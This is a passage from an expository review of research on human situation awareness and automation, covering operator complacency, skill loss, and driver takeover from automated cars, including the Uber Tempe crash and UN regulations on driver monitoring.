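Passive processing can weaken SA even if the operator is alert and has all the information. A navigator choosing a route has to work out how traffic, fuel and the deadline affect each option. Someone who only has to approve a computer's choice can do so without thinking through the alternatives. Endsley adds in *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023) that people tend to start from the computer's recommendation and then look for information that confirms or contradicts it, so a bad recommendation can distort their own assessment.

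### Facts without understanding

Endsley and Kiris tested these ideas by having people make navigation decisions for a car journey with the help of an expert system, a program that applies stored knowledge to recommend a decision. The experiment had five levels of automation, in which people decided alone, received recommendations, approved each decision before the system carried it out, could veto the system's decisions, or had no part in deciding. The expert system then failed, and everyone had to decide without it.

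Automation reduced participants' understanding of what the facts on the screen meant for the journey (Level 2 SA), but not their knowledge of the facts themselves (Level 1 SA). The loss was greatest under full automation. After the automation failed, low SA was associated with slower decisions.

If participants had stopped watching, they should have lost track of the facts too. Endsley and Kiris therefore concluded that passive processing was the most likely cause. The result fits the Cali crew's confusion about their flight computer, which Endsley classifies as a loss of Level 2 SA in her talk to the Royal Aeronautical Society. She also lists pilots' typical reactions to their automation, such as "What is it doing now?"

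In the incident reports that Jones and Endsley analysed, however, failures of perception outnumbered failures of comprehension by almost four to one. People in a fairly short experiment have little time to become bored, and they know they will be tested. An operator on a long night shift may lose track of the facts as well as their meaning. The experiment shows that comprehension can suffer even when perception does not, but not which usually fails first at work.

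### Complacency

In this research, complacency means checking a machine less than one should because it usually works. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) studied it in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* using simulated cockpit tasks. Participants followed a target with a joystick and managed fuel while an automatic system dealt with engine malfunctions. The system sometimes missed a malfunction, which participants then had to detect themselves.

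The automation's reliability stayed constant for some participants and alternated between high and low for others. Participants in the constant-reliability group detected about 33 per cent of the malfunctions that the automation missed, compared with about 82 per cent in the variable-reliability group. A separate group that only had to monitor the engines caught nearly all of the failures.

The last result suggests that trust alone does not cause complacency. People with other tasks shifted their attention away from the machine that seemed to need it least. That may have been sensible, since looking at the engines left less time for the joystick and the fuel. A missed failure therefore does not prove that an operator was complacent. A researcher would also have to establish how often a well-informed operator should have looked.

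Varying the automation's reliability is of little use as a remedy, because nobody wants it to fail more often than it must. Bainbridge rejected adding artificial failures to keep operators alert, because operators would then stop trusting the system. She also noted that engineers often install a computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account. Even an alert operator then cannot check each decision in real time, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

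### The automation conundrum

In *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), Endsley combined such findings into what she calls the automation conundrum. As automation becomes more capable and reliable, operators have less SA and are less likely to be able to take over when it fails. Christopher Wickens calls a closely related pattern the lumberjack effect, after the idea that a taller tree falls harder. More automation improves routine performance but makes failures more damaging.

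Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) tested the idea in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, a meta-analysis of 18 experiments. A higher degree of automation means the machine does more of the work or does later parts of it, such as choosing an action instead of only displaying information. With more automation in this sense, people performed better and had less workload while it worked, but they had lower SA and did worse when it failed. These problems were most likely once the machine went from analysing information to selecting actions. This agrees with Endsley and Kiris's explanation, because a person who receives a better display still has to decide what to do.

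Better automation can still be safer overall despite the conundrum, depending on the size of the improvement. The following invented figures illustrate this.

| Automation | Failures in 100,000 hours | Failures the operator corrects | Failures left uncorrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1,000 | 90% | 100 |
| Somewhat better | 500 | 70% | 150 |
| Much better | 10 | 30% | 7 |

The much better system is by far the safest, even though its operators are the worst at taking over. The system in the middle row is the most dangerous, because its automation has improved enough for operators to stop paying attention but not enough to work without them.

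We cannot tell from accident records which row a real system belongs in. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* cites a count of 26 accidents at major airlines between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots had trouble understanding or working with the automation. The count leaves out flights on which automation prevented an accident.

Endsley argues in the same paper that systems built by machine learning worsen the conundrum. They can handle a wider range of circumstances than earlier automation, so people have less reason to stay involved. Users also cannot see how these systems reach decisions, and a system that keeps learning may stop behaving as its operator expects. People are bad judges of their own SA, so they cannot rely on feeling unsure to tell them when to watch more closely. Endsley's meta-analysis of 37 studies found a very poor correlation between people's estimates of their own SA and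 objective measures of it.

### A dispute about nuclear operators

Much of the evidence for the conundrum comes from simple laboratory tasks. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, studied licensed nuclear plant operators in a full-scale control room simulator. More automation did not produce the expected pattern of benefits and drawbacks, and they questioned whether the lumberjack effect applies to complex work.

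Such operators might differ from students because they work in crews, know the plant thoroughly and have practised for its failures. Many processes in a power plant are also slow enough for a crew to rebuild its understanding before it has to act.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020) replied in *Absence of DOA Effect but No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (DOA stands for degree of automation). They objected to the kind of automation Jamieson and Skraaning had chosen and to their method of assessing SA. The experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine performance and performance after a failure. It may also have had too few participants to detect an effect. The operators' own ratings gave some support to the lumberjack pattern.

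These objections weaken the claim that the effect is absent from control rooms, but they do not show that it is present there. The meta-analysis supports the conundrum fairly well for the tasks it covered. The size of the effect in expert crews remains uncertain, so an engineer planning a control room would do better to measure it with the crews who will work there than to assume a laboratory figure.

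*The ironies of human factors* (2025) returns to Bainbridge and criticizes the whole field. It argues that specialists usually treat variation in human performance as a liability to remove or control, when it is an "indispensable asset" and few of the field's usual solutions would work without it. The nuclear results may be an example, if the crews adapted their teamwork to whatever the automation was doing. But operators have to know that something has changed before they can adapt to it, and those out of the loop are slow to notice.

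### The tasks that remain

Designers often automate a job because they regard the operator as unreliable. Bainbridge's best-known irony of automation is that they then leave the operator with whatever they could not work out how to automate, which tends to be the rare and difficult cases. The operator needs more skill than before for these cases, but gets less practice because the machine does the ordinary work.

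Bainbridge gives the example of a process operator who must bring a reading to a new level. An experienced operator makes a few well-judged adjustments, and the process moves smoothly to the target. An inexperienced one overshoots and overcorrects, so the process swings back and forth. She argues that an expert who has only been monitoring may have become inexperienced again. Such an operator has to wait to see what each adjustment does and, if the process swings, cannot easily tell whether the original fault or a clumsy correction is the cause.

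Knowledge also fades, because people find it harder to recall what they seldom use. Operators also need current knowledge of the process, which takes time to build. Bainbridge notes that manual operators may come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant is doing. An operator who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time. Bainbridge was also concerned that early automated plants depended on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would never acquire those skills.

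Bainbridge supported her argument with other people's research and did not measure how quickly operators lose their skills. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested sixteen airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator, varying how much automation they could use. The pilots' instrument scanning and hand-flying were mostly intact, even though they seldom practised them. But they had frequent and significant problems with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, deciding what to do next, and recognising when an instrument had failed.

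Consistent practice can explain the difference. The controls respond in much the same way on every flight, but the aircraft's position and the next step are different each time. Bainbridge expected physical skills to deteriorate too, especially the fine judgement of how much to adjust and when. The pilots' results suggest she was too pessimistic about hand-flying, but not about diagnosis.

Sixteen pilots is a small sample, and the researchers did not have scores from before these pilots began flying automated aircraft, so some may never have been good at navigating without a map. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep these cognitive skills if they remain actively engaged while supervising the automation. If so, practising take-offs and landings by hand would maintain manual flying skill, which needs that practice least.

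### Whether practised skill helps someone who only watches

Some of the experience an operator gains from years of controlling a process by hand carries over to monitoring it. Experienced drivers predict hazards better than novices even when they are only watching a film. In *The Transfer of Failure-Detection Skills between Monitoring and Controlling Dynamic Systems*, Kessel and Wickens (1982) had people monitor a simulated system and detect changes in how it responded. Those who had first trained by controlling the system detected the changes better than those who had trained only by monitoring.

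People usually detect changes faster and more reliably when they control a process than when they monitor it. Kaber and Endsley report much evidence for this, and Gugerty's comparison of drivers with passengers suggests the same.

A possible explanation is that a person's own control actions cue many automatic routines. This is an inference from several findings, and none of these experiments tested it directly. A driver who turns the wheel expects the car to turn by a certain amount, and notices at once if it turns less because the road is icy. A driver watching the car steer itself has no such exact expectation. Plans also trigger routines, as in Norman and Shallice's account of action. A driver about to change lanes checks the mirror out of habit, but if the car decides when to change lanes, nothing triggers the habit.

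Bainbridge gives this explanation some support. She writes that manual operators notice when something is wrong with the readings they use to control the process, but may be as poor as anyone at noticing changes in other readings. Controlling the process makes them look at certain instruments at the right moments without having to decide to. An operator who only monitors the process has to keep deciding to look, though no action depends on it.

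If the inference is correct, experience helps people who monitor a system interpret what they look at but does much less to make them look. Researchers could test this by recording skilled operators at work, inserting faults in the recordings, and showing the recordings to equally skilled viewers. Half of the viewers would get a signal identifying each instrument when the original operator checked it. If the signals removed most of the disadvantage of watching rather than operating, the main cause would be the missing prompt to look. If they made little difference, the cause would more likely be the lost feel of the controls or the lack of exact expectations.

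### Sharing the work with the machine

One remedy is to give the machine only part of the work, so that the operator stays involved. Kaber and Endsley divided control into four tasks: monitoring, generating options, selecting one and carrying it out. They defined ten levels of automation according to how the operator and the machine divide these tasks. The table shows five of the levels and omits the monitoring task.

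| Level | Generates options | Selects one | Carries it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual control | Person | Person | Person |
| Action support | Person | Person | Both |
| Batch processing | Person | Person | Computer |
| Automated decision making | Both | Computer | Computer |
| Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer |

Thirty students used the ten levels in a simulation where they had to eliminate coloured boxes before they reached the centre of the screen. The students couldn't eliminate every box, so they had to plan. In two of the four ten-minute trials, the automation failed three times and left them in manual control for a minute. In the other two, the researchers used SAGAT to measure SA.

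While the automation worked, the students dealt with the most boxes under action support and batch processing, where they did the planning and the computer helped carry it out. They dealt with fewer when they and the computer generated options together, perhaps because considering the computer's suggestions was extra work.

The help that was most useful in normal operation left people least prepared for a failure. Endsley and Kaber's *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), which appears to be a fuller report of the same experiment, found that people recovered less well if they had not been carrying out the actions themselves. According to Endsley's talk, recovery was slowest when people had been able to queue tasks in advance, which batch processing presumably allowed.

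The 1999 paper also found higher SA and lower workload when the computer selected the options. This is hard to reconcile with the rule that more automation means less SA, and with Endsley and Kiris's finding that people understand less when a machine decides for them. Perhaps the students in the 1999 experiment were so busy that they gained more from the attention they saved than they lost by not choosing. The navigation decisions in Endsley and Kiris's experiment may have left people more time to think, so the help made little difference. Neither experiment lasted long enough to show what happens when skills fade over months.

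*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* describes the results on intermediate automation as "somewhat mixed", which still seems fair. Designers cannot assume that an intermediate level is safest. They need to know which function the operator must be ready to resume, and keep the operator practised in it.

### Returning control for a while

Another remedy is to let the operator take control from time to time. Bainbridge suggested a short period of hands-on control in every shift, or simulator practice where that would be absurd. She knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present at night to stop the operators from switching the process to manual. Switching to manual gave the operators the practice she recommends, though managers presumably saw it as disobedience.

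In *Effects of Adaptive Task Allocation on Monitoring of Automated Systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) found that participants who took over the automated engine task for ten minutes in the middle of a session were better at detecting the automation's failures afterwards. A short period of manual control therefore seems to improve monitoring as well as preserve manual skill. The experiment could not show whether the effect would last through a working day or persist after operators had switched between manual and automated control hundreds of times.

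Switching between manual and automatic control adds work, and Endsley cites studies in which people who turned automation on during a busy period became even busier. Operators should therefore take manual control when the process is calm, but then they practise only in calm conditions. This keeps them familiar with the normal behaviour of the process, which should help them notice a departure from it, but it does not teach them to deal with a rare fault.

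Operators need a simulator to practise handling rare faults, but a simulator cannot reproduce faults that nobody has anticipated. Bainbridge therefore recommends teaching operators general problem-solving strategies instead of a fixed response to each fault. She considers it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to work out what to do when the instructions do not cover the situation.

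How much any of this helps depends on how quickly a failure develops. If operators can leave the process alone for several minutes, they have time to work out what is happening. If they have less time, Bainbridge suggests that they may be able to gain some with manual responses they have practised until these are automatic, such as steadying an aircraft before trying to find out what went wrong. Operators need frequent practice on a realistic simulator to do this. For failures that develop within a few seconds, she wants a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, she thinks they should not build the process.

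## Drivers who supervise or take over from automated cars

In a car, a failure can become a crash within seconds. Bainbridge wanted a reliable automatic response to failures that fast, but car makers often rely on the driver instead. With partial automation (SAE Level 2), the driver has to maintain SA through long periods with little to do. With conditional automation (SAE Level 3), the driver may be reading or watching a film when a takeover request comes, and then has to rebuild SA quickly.

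### Supervising partial automation

Endsley drove a Tesla Model S for six months and recorded her own SA and her problems with the car's automation. She reported in 2017 that her SA became more variable and that she was susceptible to distraction and mode confusion, in which a driver loses track of which automated functions are on. She also reported that she intervened at separate moments instead of controlling the car continuously, and that she had to make more complex decisions.

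The sample is unusual because it consists of one driver, who also developed the leading theory of SA. But over six months she could run into problems that an hour in a simulator would probably not produce.

Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues interviewed 103 Tesla drivers in 2022 for *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta* (2023). Both systems are partial automation. Standard Autopilot steers and controls speed on highways, and FSD Beta, which 82 per cent of the drivers also had, extended this to city streets. Tesla told users that FSD Beta might "do the wrong thing at the worst time". The table shows how many drivers mentioned each effect.

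| Effect | With Autopilot | With FSD Beta |
|---|---|---|
| More SA | 47 | – |
| Less workload | 73 | – |
| More workload | – | 25 |
| More stress | – | 19 |
| Eyes off the road, failure to monitor | 46 | – |
| Mind-wandering or falling asleep | 15 | – |

The 47 drivers who reported more situation awareness were all describing standard Autopilot. One explained that not having to make small steering corrections let them pay attention to nearby cars. The usual argument for automaticity is that practice frees attention in the same way.

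Tesla's FSD Beta kept drivers alert because it was unreliable. One driver counted 43 disengagements on an 11-mile round trip, and 31 drivers said they were better prepared to take over with FSD Beta than with Autopilot. This is consistent with Endsley's automation conundrum, which holds that the more reliable automation is, the less likely its operators are to be aware of critical information and able to take over when needed.

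There is reason to doubt the reports of greater SA. Self-ratings of SA are generally unreliable, and the same interviews contain many accounts of not watching the road. One driver had gone 44 miles on Autopilot without looking up. Another was talking to a passenger when the car ran over a block of Styrofoam. The researchers also recruited through Tesla forums and owners' groups, whose members probably like the product more than most people do.

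Drivers may also notice more things that don't help them drive. One of the drivers who reported greater SA spent the time counting other motorists on their phones. Jalal Eddine and colleagues tested this more directly. Twenty-seven people drove a simulated highway for ten minutes manually and ten minutes with partial automation, passing ten billboards each time, and then took a surprise memory test. They were more likely to look at the billboards when the automation was on, and they recognised more of them afterwards. Drivers who remember more of the roadside could feel more aware, but remembering billboards doesn't help them predict what the next car will do. The road was straight and had no car ahead, so the participants may have judged correctly that it was safe to look away. Jalal Eddine and colleagues also cite a study in which drivers looked at the road 76 per cent of the time in manual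 driving and 64 per cent with automation.

Drivers who supervise an automated car also respond later to hazards. In the simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, drivers made their first relevant manoeuvre later, and closer to a collision, when the car was steering itself. Most had responded proactively when driving by hand. However, automation did not consistently delay their first look at a hazard, so the extra time must have come after that look.

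### Crashing with eyes on the obstacle

Victor and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, found a more extreme case of looking without acting when 106 drivers supervised highly reliable automation in three test-track experiments. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, analysed the responses of 76 of these drivers step by step.

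Each of the 76 participants sat at the wheel of a Volvo that followed another car for 30 minutes at up to 70 kilometres an hour. In this "Wizard of Oz" set-up, a safety driver in the back seat played the part of the automated system. The researchers had told participants to supervise continuously and that they could steer or brake at any time. They had also given objects in the lane as an example of something the system could not handle. Participants who looked away too long or too often got a reminder.

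After half an hour, participants approached a rubbish bag or an inflatable car. They could first see this object from 206 metres away, about 11 seconds before they would reach it. The car in front then hid the object, and suddenly changed lanes to reveal it again about 60 metres, or three seconds, away. The test car neither braked nor gave a warning.

Twenty-one of the 76 drivers (28 per cent) hit the object while looking at it. The reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, as intended. But the 30 drivers who had to hold the wheel responded no differently from the 46 who did not. Some of the 46 hit the object without ever touching the wheel.

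These drivers saw the object in their path, so they had Level 1 SA of it, but those who crashed wrongly projected that the car would avoid it. Afterwards, 95 per cent of them said they had expected the car to act, and 77 per cent said they had not realised that they needed to act or had realised it too late. A supervising driver's SA therefore has to include the automation and what it is about to do, as well as the road.

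The drivers had heard about this limitation less than an hour before. Half an hour of faultless driving apparently outweighed the explanation, much as long practice outweighed the announcement of the swap in Shiffrin and Schneider's experiment. The result also casts some doubt on the idea that braking for a looming object is automatic. Engstrom and colleagues argued that mental load leaves this response intact, but an expectation may suppress it, or it may depend on the driver already using the pedals. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

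All the drivers who crashed reported high trust in the automation, but they gave their ratings afterwards, knowing that they had waited for the car to act. Participants may also have assumed that the researchers, who had a safety driver on board, would never let them hit anything, which would make them more passive than drivers on a public road. Where drivers looked still mattered, since a further analysis that Pipkorn and colleagues cite found that 70 per cent of those who crashed had looked at the road ahead relatively little during the preceding half-hour. They were looking in the right place when they needed to act, but their earlier behaviour suggests that they had already left the driving to the car.

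### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Uber was developing a driverless car, but an employee sat behind the wheel to supervise the system, so she had much the same duty as a driver using partial automation. *Preface to the Special Issue on Assessment and Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring* places the crash among several setbacks that followed decades of warnings about such supervision.

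In *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash.

| Time before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 s | The system detects a woman pushing a bicycle across the road, and classifies her as a vehicle |
| Next 4 s | It keeps changing the classification, between vehicle, bicycle and other object |
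| 1.2 s | It registers that a collision is imminent, but holds back from braking for one second |
| About 1 s | The operator looks up at the road |
| 0.2 s | The system sounds a warning and begins to slow the car |
| 0.02 s | The operator begins to steer |

Whenever the classification changed, the system discarded the woman's earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. Uber had added the one-second delay to prevent unnecessary emergency braking, and relied on the operator to handle real emergencies. But the warning came when the car was about four metres from the woman, too late for anyone to react.

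The operator had been streaming a television programme on her phone. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or at least reduce the impact, and named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. Unlike the drivers on the test track, the operator lacked Level 1 SA.

The NTSB also examined Uber's part in the crash, whereas the accident reports that Dekker criticises stop at the operator's lapse. Uber had reduced the crew from two people to one a few months earlier. Its managers rarely checked the video from inside the cars, and its engineers had disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving. The NTSB listed Uber's poor assessment of risk, its weak oversight of operators and its failure to counter complacency as contributing factors. One could still object to ranking these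 below the operator's lapse, because a company that asks one person to watch a mostly reliable machine, night after night, should expect that person's attention to drift.

Ordinary cars with partial automation can also fail to give the driver a useful warning. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes a crash on an urban expressway in December 2022, on a clear night with street lighting. The car approached a construction zone marked with cones and signs but gave no warning or takeover request. It braked and steered only at the last moment and ran into the back of an engineering vehicle.

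### The steps of a takeover

A driver using conditional automation can expect a request to take over. According to Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) in *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders*, the driver then has to notice and interpret the request, look back at the road, choose an action, carry it out and stabilise the car. The driver also has to understand the traffic after looking at the road and before choosing an action.

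Researchers usually define takeover time as the time between the request and the driver's first deliberate input. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) count an input as deliberate if it turns the steering wheel by more than two degrees or presses the brake pedal beyond 10 per cent of its travel. Their systematic review of 100 articles, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, cites an earlier analysis in which the average takeover time was 2.72 seconds, although the averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The time budget is how long the driver has between the request and reaching the obstacle, or whatever else the car cannot handle. Many experiments set it at seven seconds.

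Suppose a car travelling at 100 kilometres an hour, or about 28 metres a second, issues a takeover request seven seconds before it would reach a crash in its lane. The times for the steps below are invented, but those up to the driver's first input add up to 2.7 seconds.

| Step | Time | Distance | Total distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice the request | 0.4 s | 11 m | 11 m |
| Look at the road | 0.5 s | 14 m | 25 m |
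| Understand the situation | 1.0 s | 28 m | 53 m |
| Decide what to do | 0.5 s | 14 m | 67 m |
| Act (first steering or braking) | 0.3 s | 8 m | 75 m |
| Change lanes and stabilise the car | 4.3 s | 119 m | 194 m |

In practice the steps overlap, and a driver who brakes will travel less far. Even so, the car travels 75 metres before an average driver uses any of the controls.

### Time to act and time to understand

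According to *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators*, Lu and colleagues showed people videos of traffic on a three-lane road and asked them to reproduce the layout of the cars. People needed 7 to 20 seconds of video to do this, and 20 seconds or more to judge the other cars' speeds relative to their own. The same article cites work in which drivers took about 8 seconds to become aware of latent hazards and about 12 seconds to feel safe enough to take over.

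At 100 kilometres an hour, a car covers 194 metres in 7 seconds and 556 metres in 20. So with a seven-second time budget, the driver in the example would at best understand the layout of the traffic at about the moment of reaching the obstacle.

Drivers in experiments usually still take over successfully, because they can act on much less than complete knowledge of the traffic. Someone who has to avoid one stationary car mainly needs to know whether the next lane is free. Lu's participants had to place every vehicle, which is more than most emergencies require. Steering round an obstacle is also a practised skill, so the driver can start before understanding much else about the situation. But a driver who changes lanes without knowing how fast the car behind is approaching relies partly on luck. A quick first response is therefore weak evidence that the driver has recovered SA.

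Liang and colleagues also point out that most takeovers cluster at short times while a minority take much longer, so a car designed for the average driver will give the slowest drivers too little time. In one study they cite, takeover times ranged from 1.4 to 6.7 seconds. If those drivers had been given seven seconds to take over, the slowest would have had 0.3 seconds left, in which a car at 100 kilometres an hour travels about 8 metres.

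The traffic situation can matter more than what the driver was doing beforehand. In another study in their review, young drivers with no other task took 2.58 seconds to respond in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in heavy traffic. A phone conversation added less than 0.4 seconds at any traffic density. Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a simulator study, *When Context Dominates*. Drivers took over for a pedestrian or for a crash ahead while doing nothing else, conversing, or performing a memory task. Their manoeuvres were longer and more variable for the pedestrian than for the crash, while the conversation and memory task had smaller effects on how they controlled the car.

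A likely reason is that the driver has to predict where a pedestrian will go, whereas a wrecked car stays still. If so, takeovers are hardest when they require the driver to predict what will happen next (Level 3 SA). Conversations and memory tasks leave the driver's eyes free to watch the road, so these results don't show how well someone absorbed in a film would perform.

Most takeover research has used simulators, as *Driver Visual Attention Before and After Take-Over Requests During Automated Driving* notes. Liang and colleagues compare the simulator results with 1,143 takeovers that four manufacturers recorded in real cars, where the average takeover time was only 1.14 seconds. The manufacturers' drivers were probably supervising a test car and already watching the road, which the user of a Level 3 car need not do, so the difference does not necessarily mean that simulators make people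 slower.

### Situation awareness and spare capacity

If automatic driving skill helps in a takeover, it should do so by leaving the driver with spare capacity. In *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025) defined spare capacity as what drivers can handle minus what the task demands, and compared its role with that of SA.

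Fifty-seven people each took over from an automated car nine times on a simulated motorway at 100 kilometres an hour, with seven seconds to respond each time. Traffic varied from none to 20 vehicles per kilometre, and the participants had been doing memory tasks of varying difficulty. The researchers analysed 466 takeovers. They predicted the result of each one from driver characteristics, such as age and experience, then checked how much the typical prediction error fell when they added information about SA or spare capacity.

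| Result to predict | Error reduction from SA | Error reduction from spare capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Time to press the button for manual control | 9% | 3% (not significant) |
| Time to look at the road | 10% | 1% (not significant) |
| Takeover time | 6% | 12% |
| Driver's sense of the risk of an accident | 13% | 26% |

SA was more useful for predicting drivers' immediate reactions, while spare capacity was more useful for predicting when they took deliberate control. Adding SA to spare capacity did not significantly improve the prediction of takeover time. Years of driving experience were not a significant predictor either, perhaps because experience helps mainly by freeing capacity.

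This gives some support to the argument that automaticity frees attention, but the measures are subjective. Drivers rated their own capability and the demands of the task after each takeover, and a driver who had just been frightened would probably rate both the demands and the risk as high. The researchers measured SA partly with questions from the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, which cover spare attention, so the concepts of SA and spare attention overlap. The participants also knew that a request would come within about a minute, and they always had to respond by changing lanes. SA at the moment of the request might matter much more after an hour of uneventful automated driving.

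### Monitoring the driver

Many cars check whether the driver is holding the wheel, which is easy to measure but a poor sign of attention. Some drivers interviewed by Nordhoff and colleagues had hung weights on the wheel to trigger the sensor, and one had nodded off on a long drive with a weight in place. Tesla drivers in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* also describe warnings to hold the wheel when their hands were already on it. Drivers who get repeated false alarms are likely to learn to ignore the warning.

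A camera can check where the driver is looking, and would have been useful in Tempe if somebody had acted on what it recorded. It would have helped less with the drivers who crashed while looking at a rubbish bag. Victor and colleagues' reminders kept drivers' eyes on the road but did not ensure that they understood they had to act. Monitoring over a longer period might work better, because most of the drivers who crashed had spent little time looking at the road beforehand.

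Other researchers hope to infer the driver's state from wearable sensors. Fernandez-Matellan, Puertas-Ramirez and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Classification of Scenario-Derived Operational Driver-State Classes from Non-Intrusive Wearable Signals*, recorded heart rate, skin conductance, skin temperature and wrist movement during partially automated drives on real roads. They trained a program to distinguish four scripted conditions, including resting in a parked car and driving manually. It was right 60 per cent of the time when trained on earlier sessions with the same driver, and 50 per cent when trained on other people. Guessing among four equally common conditions would give 25 per cent. The main results come from one driver, and a program that can distinguish a parked car from a moving one may still be unable to detect whether the driver has understood the traffic.

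Another option is to reverse the roles, so that the person drives and the computer takes control only when an eye tracker detects distraction. De Winter and colleagues tested such a system in a simulator with 91 participants. The car does not announce this backup, so that drivers will be less inclined to rely on it. In principle, drivers keep the feedback and practice that come from steering, which they lose when they only supervise. A driver who discovers the backup might still come to depend on it.

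### Warnings, displays and early notice

A warning can tell the driver where to look or steer. Arabian, Goodridge and Merat (2025), in *Asynchrony of directional auditory warnings and visual information*, tested such warnings with 48 drivers in a simulated, partially automated car travelling at 97 kilometres an hour. The screens went grey for a few seconds. When the road reappeared, the automation was off, a stationary vehicle was three seconds ahead, and a truck blocked one of the lanes beside it. The driver heard "left", "right" or just "look" over headphones.

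| Warning | First steering movement | First movement in the right direction |
|---|---|---|
| Side with the free lane | 0.51 s | 94% |
| Side with the hazard | 0.55 s | 95% |
| "Look" | 0.93 s | 86% |

With directional warnings, drivers responded about 0.4 seconds, or 11 metres, sooner and steered less violently. Part of the gain may be a head start, because the voice often began shortly before the road reappeared, which is when the researchers started timing. Each driver also faced 48 of these emergencies in about 15 minutes, so they were far better prepared than drivers on an ordinary journey.

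Such warnings let the driver act before understanding the scene. This is useful in a three-second emergency, but the response is only as good as the car's information. A car that has not detected an obstacle cannot warn the driver which side it is on, as happened to the test-track drivers. The words must also keep the same meaning. In one half of the experiment "left" meant that the left lane was free, and in the other half it meant that the hazard was there. If manufacturers chose different conventions, a driver who had learned one until it was automatic could steer the wrong way in another manufacturer's car.

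A reliability display is meant to prepare the driver earlier by showing how close the automation is to its limits. Monsaingeon, Caroux and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal interface and reliability displays*, had 40 drivers use partial automation in a simulator once a week for three weeks. Some drivers saw a basic display of which functions were on. The others also saw a cloud that grew and turned from yellow to red as a limit approached, and they heard sounds and felt vibrations when the car stopped steering.

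The fuller display improved drivers' knowledge of what the automation could do. In fog, it also improved their control after the automation stopped steering. They strayed an average of about 0.30 metres from the centre of the lane, compared with 0.43 metres for the others. The display made no significant difference to control on sharp bends, on roads without markings or behind slow traffic, so knowing that a system has a limit evidently does not ensure that a driver will cope well on reaching it. Practice sometimes helped in these situations. On roads without markings, the average deviation across both groups fell from 1.42 metres in the first session to 1.07 in the last.

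Earlier notice gives the driver time to rebuild SA. *Optimal Time Intervals in Two-Stage Takeover Warning Systems* cites a study in which takeover requests made 10 to 60 seconds ahead led to safer takeovers. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* brings together studies showing that the best amount of notice depends on the measure. In one study, drivers reacted fastest with three seconds' notice, but reacted most safely and found the task least demanding with seven. In another, SA was best with 16 to 30 seconds. A designer who tried only to minimise takeover time would therefore give drivers too little notice for the safest reactions or the best SA.

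A takeover request can also come too early, because drivers may mistake it for a false alarm. Liang, Calvert and van Lint suggest that the car should predict how long its driver will need in the current situation and add a buffer. In the studies they compared, the recommended time budgets exceeded the average takeover time by about six seconds. With a six-second buffer, a driver who needs 2.7 seconds would get 8.7 seconds of notice, in which a car at 100 kilometres an hour travels 242 metres. A driver who needs 6.7 seconds would get 12.7 seconds, or 353 metres.

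Another possibility is a two-stage warning, in which a first signal prepares the driver and a later one requests the takeover. This works only if the driver notices the first signal. Wang and colleagues tried a peppermint scent as the first signal in a small exploratory test with 18 people. When the cue to release the scent came three seconds before the audible takeover request, drivers reported smelling it in only two of eight trials. Sounds or lights should reach drivers more reliably.

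Drivers can be given early notice of limits of the automation that the car can predict, such as the end of a motorway or a mapped construction zone. Sudden events, such as a load falling off a lorry, leave no time for early notice, so the car has to brake or steer by itself, whether or not it also requests a takeover.

### What the rules ask of drivers

In the United States, the states write most of the rules for drivers, while NHTSA regulates the vehicles. A person using partial automation is still the driver and has the usual duties. In April 2024, NHTSA closed a long investigation of Tesla's Autopilot and concluded that its checks on driver engagement were too weak for the freedom it gave drivers. In 59 of the crashes the agency examined, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds before the impact, and in 19 of those for at least ten. The participants on the test track had only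 three seconds after the car ahead moved out of the way. NHTSA's figures cannot show how many of the Tesla drivers were looking elsewhere and how many saw the hazard but expected the car to deal with it.

UN vehicle regulations, which the UK and the European Union apply but the United States does not, place requirements on the car. Pipkorn and colleagues describe the rule for steering assistance in 2017, which required the car to give a visual warning after 15 seconds without hands on the wheel and add a sound after 30. Regulation No. 171, in force since September 2024, covers partial automation more broadly. The car must monitor whether the driver is disengaged, including where the driver is looking, and must escalate its warnings if the driver does not respond. This improves on checking the hands alone, but a driver can pass these checks and still misunderstand what the car will do.

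Regulation No. 157 covers conditional automation on motorway-type roads. The car must check that the driver is available to take over. If the driver does not respond to a takeover request, the car must stop, but it must normally wait at least ten seconds after the request before it begins to do so. Ten seconds is well above the average takeover time but near the lower end of the 7 to 20 seconds that Lu's participants needed to reconstruct the traffic.

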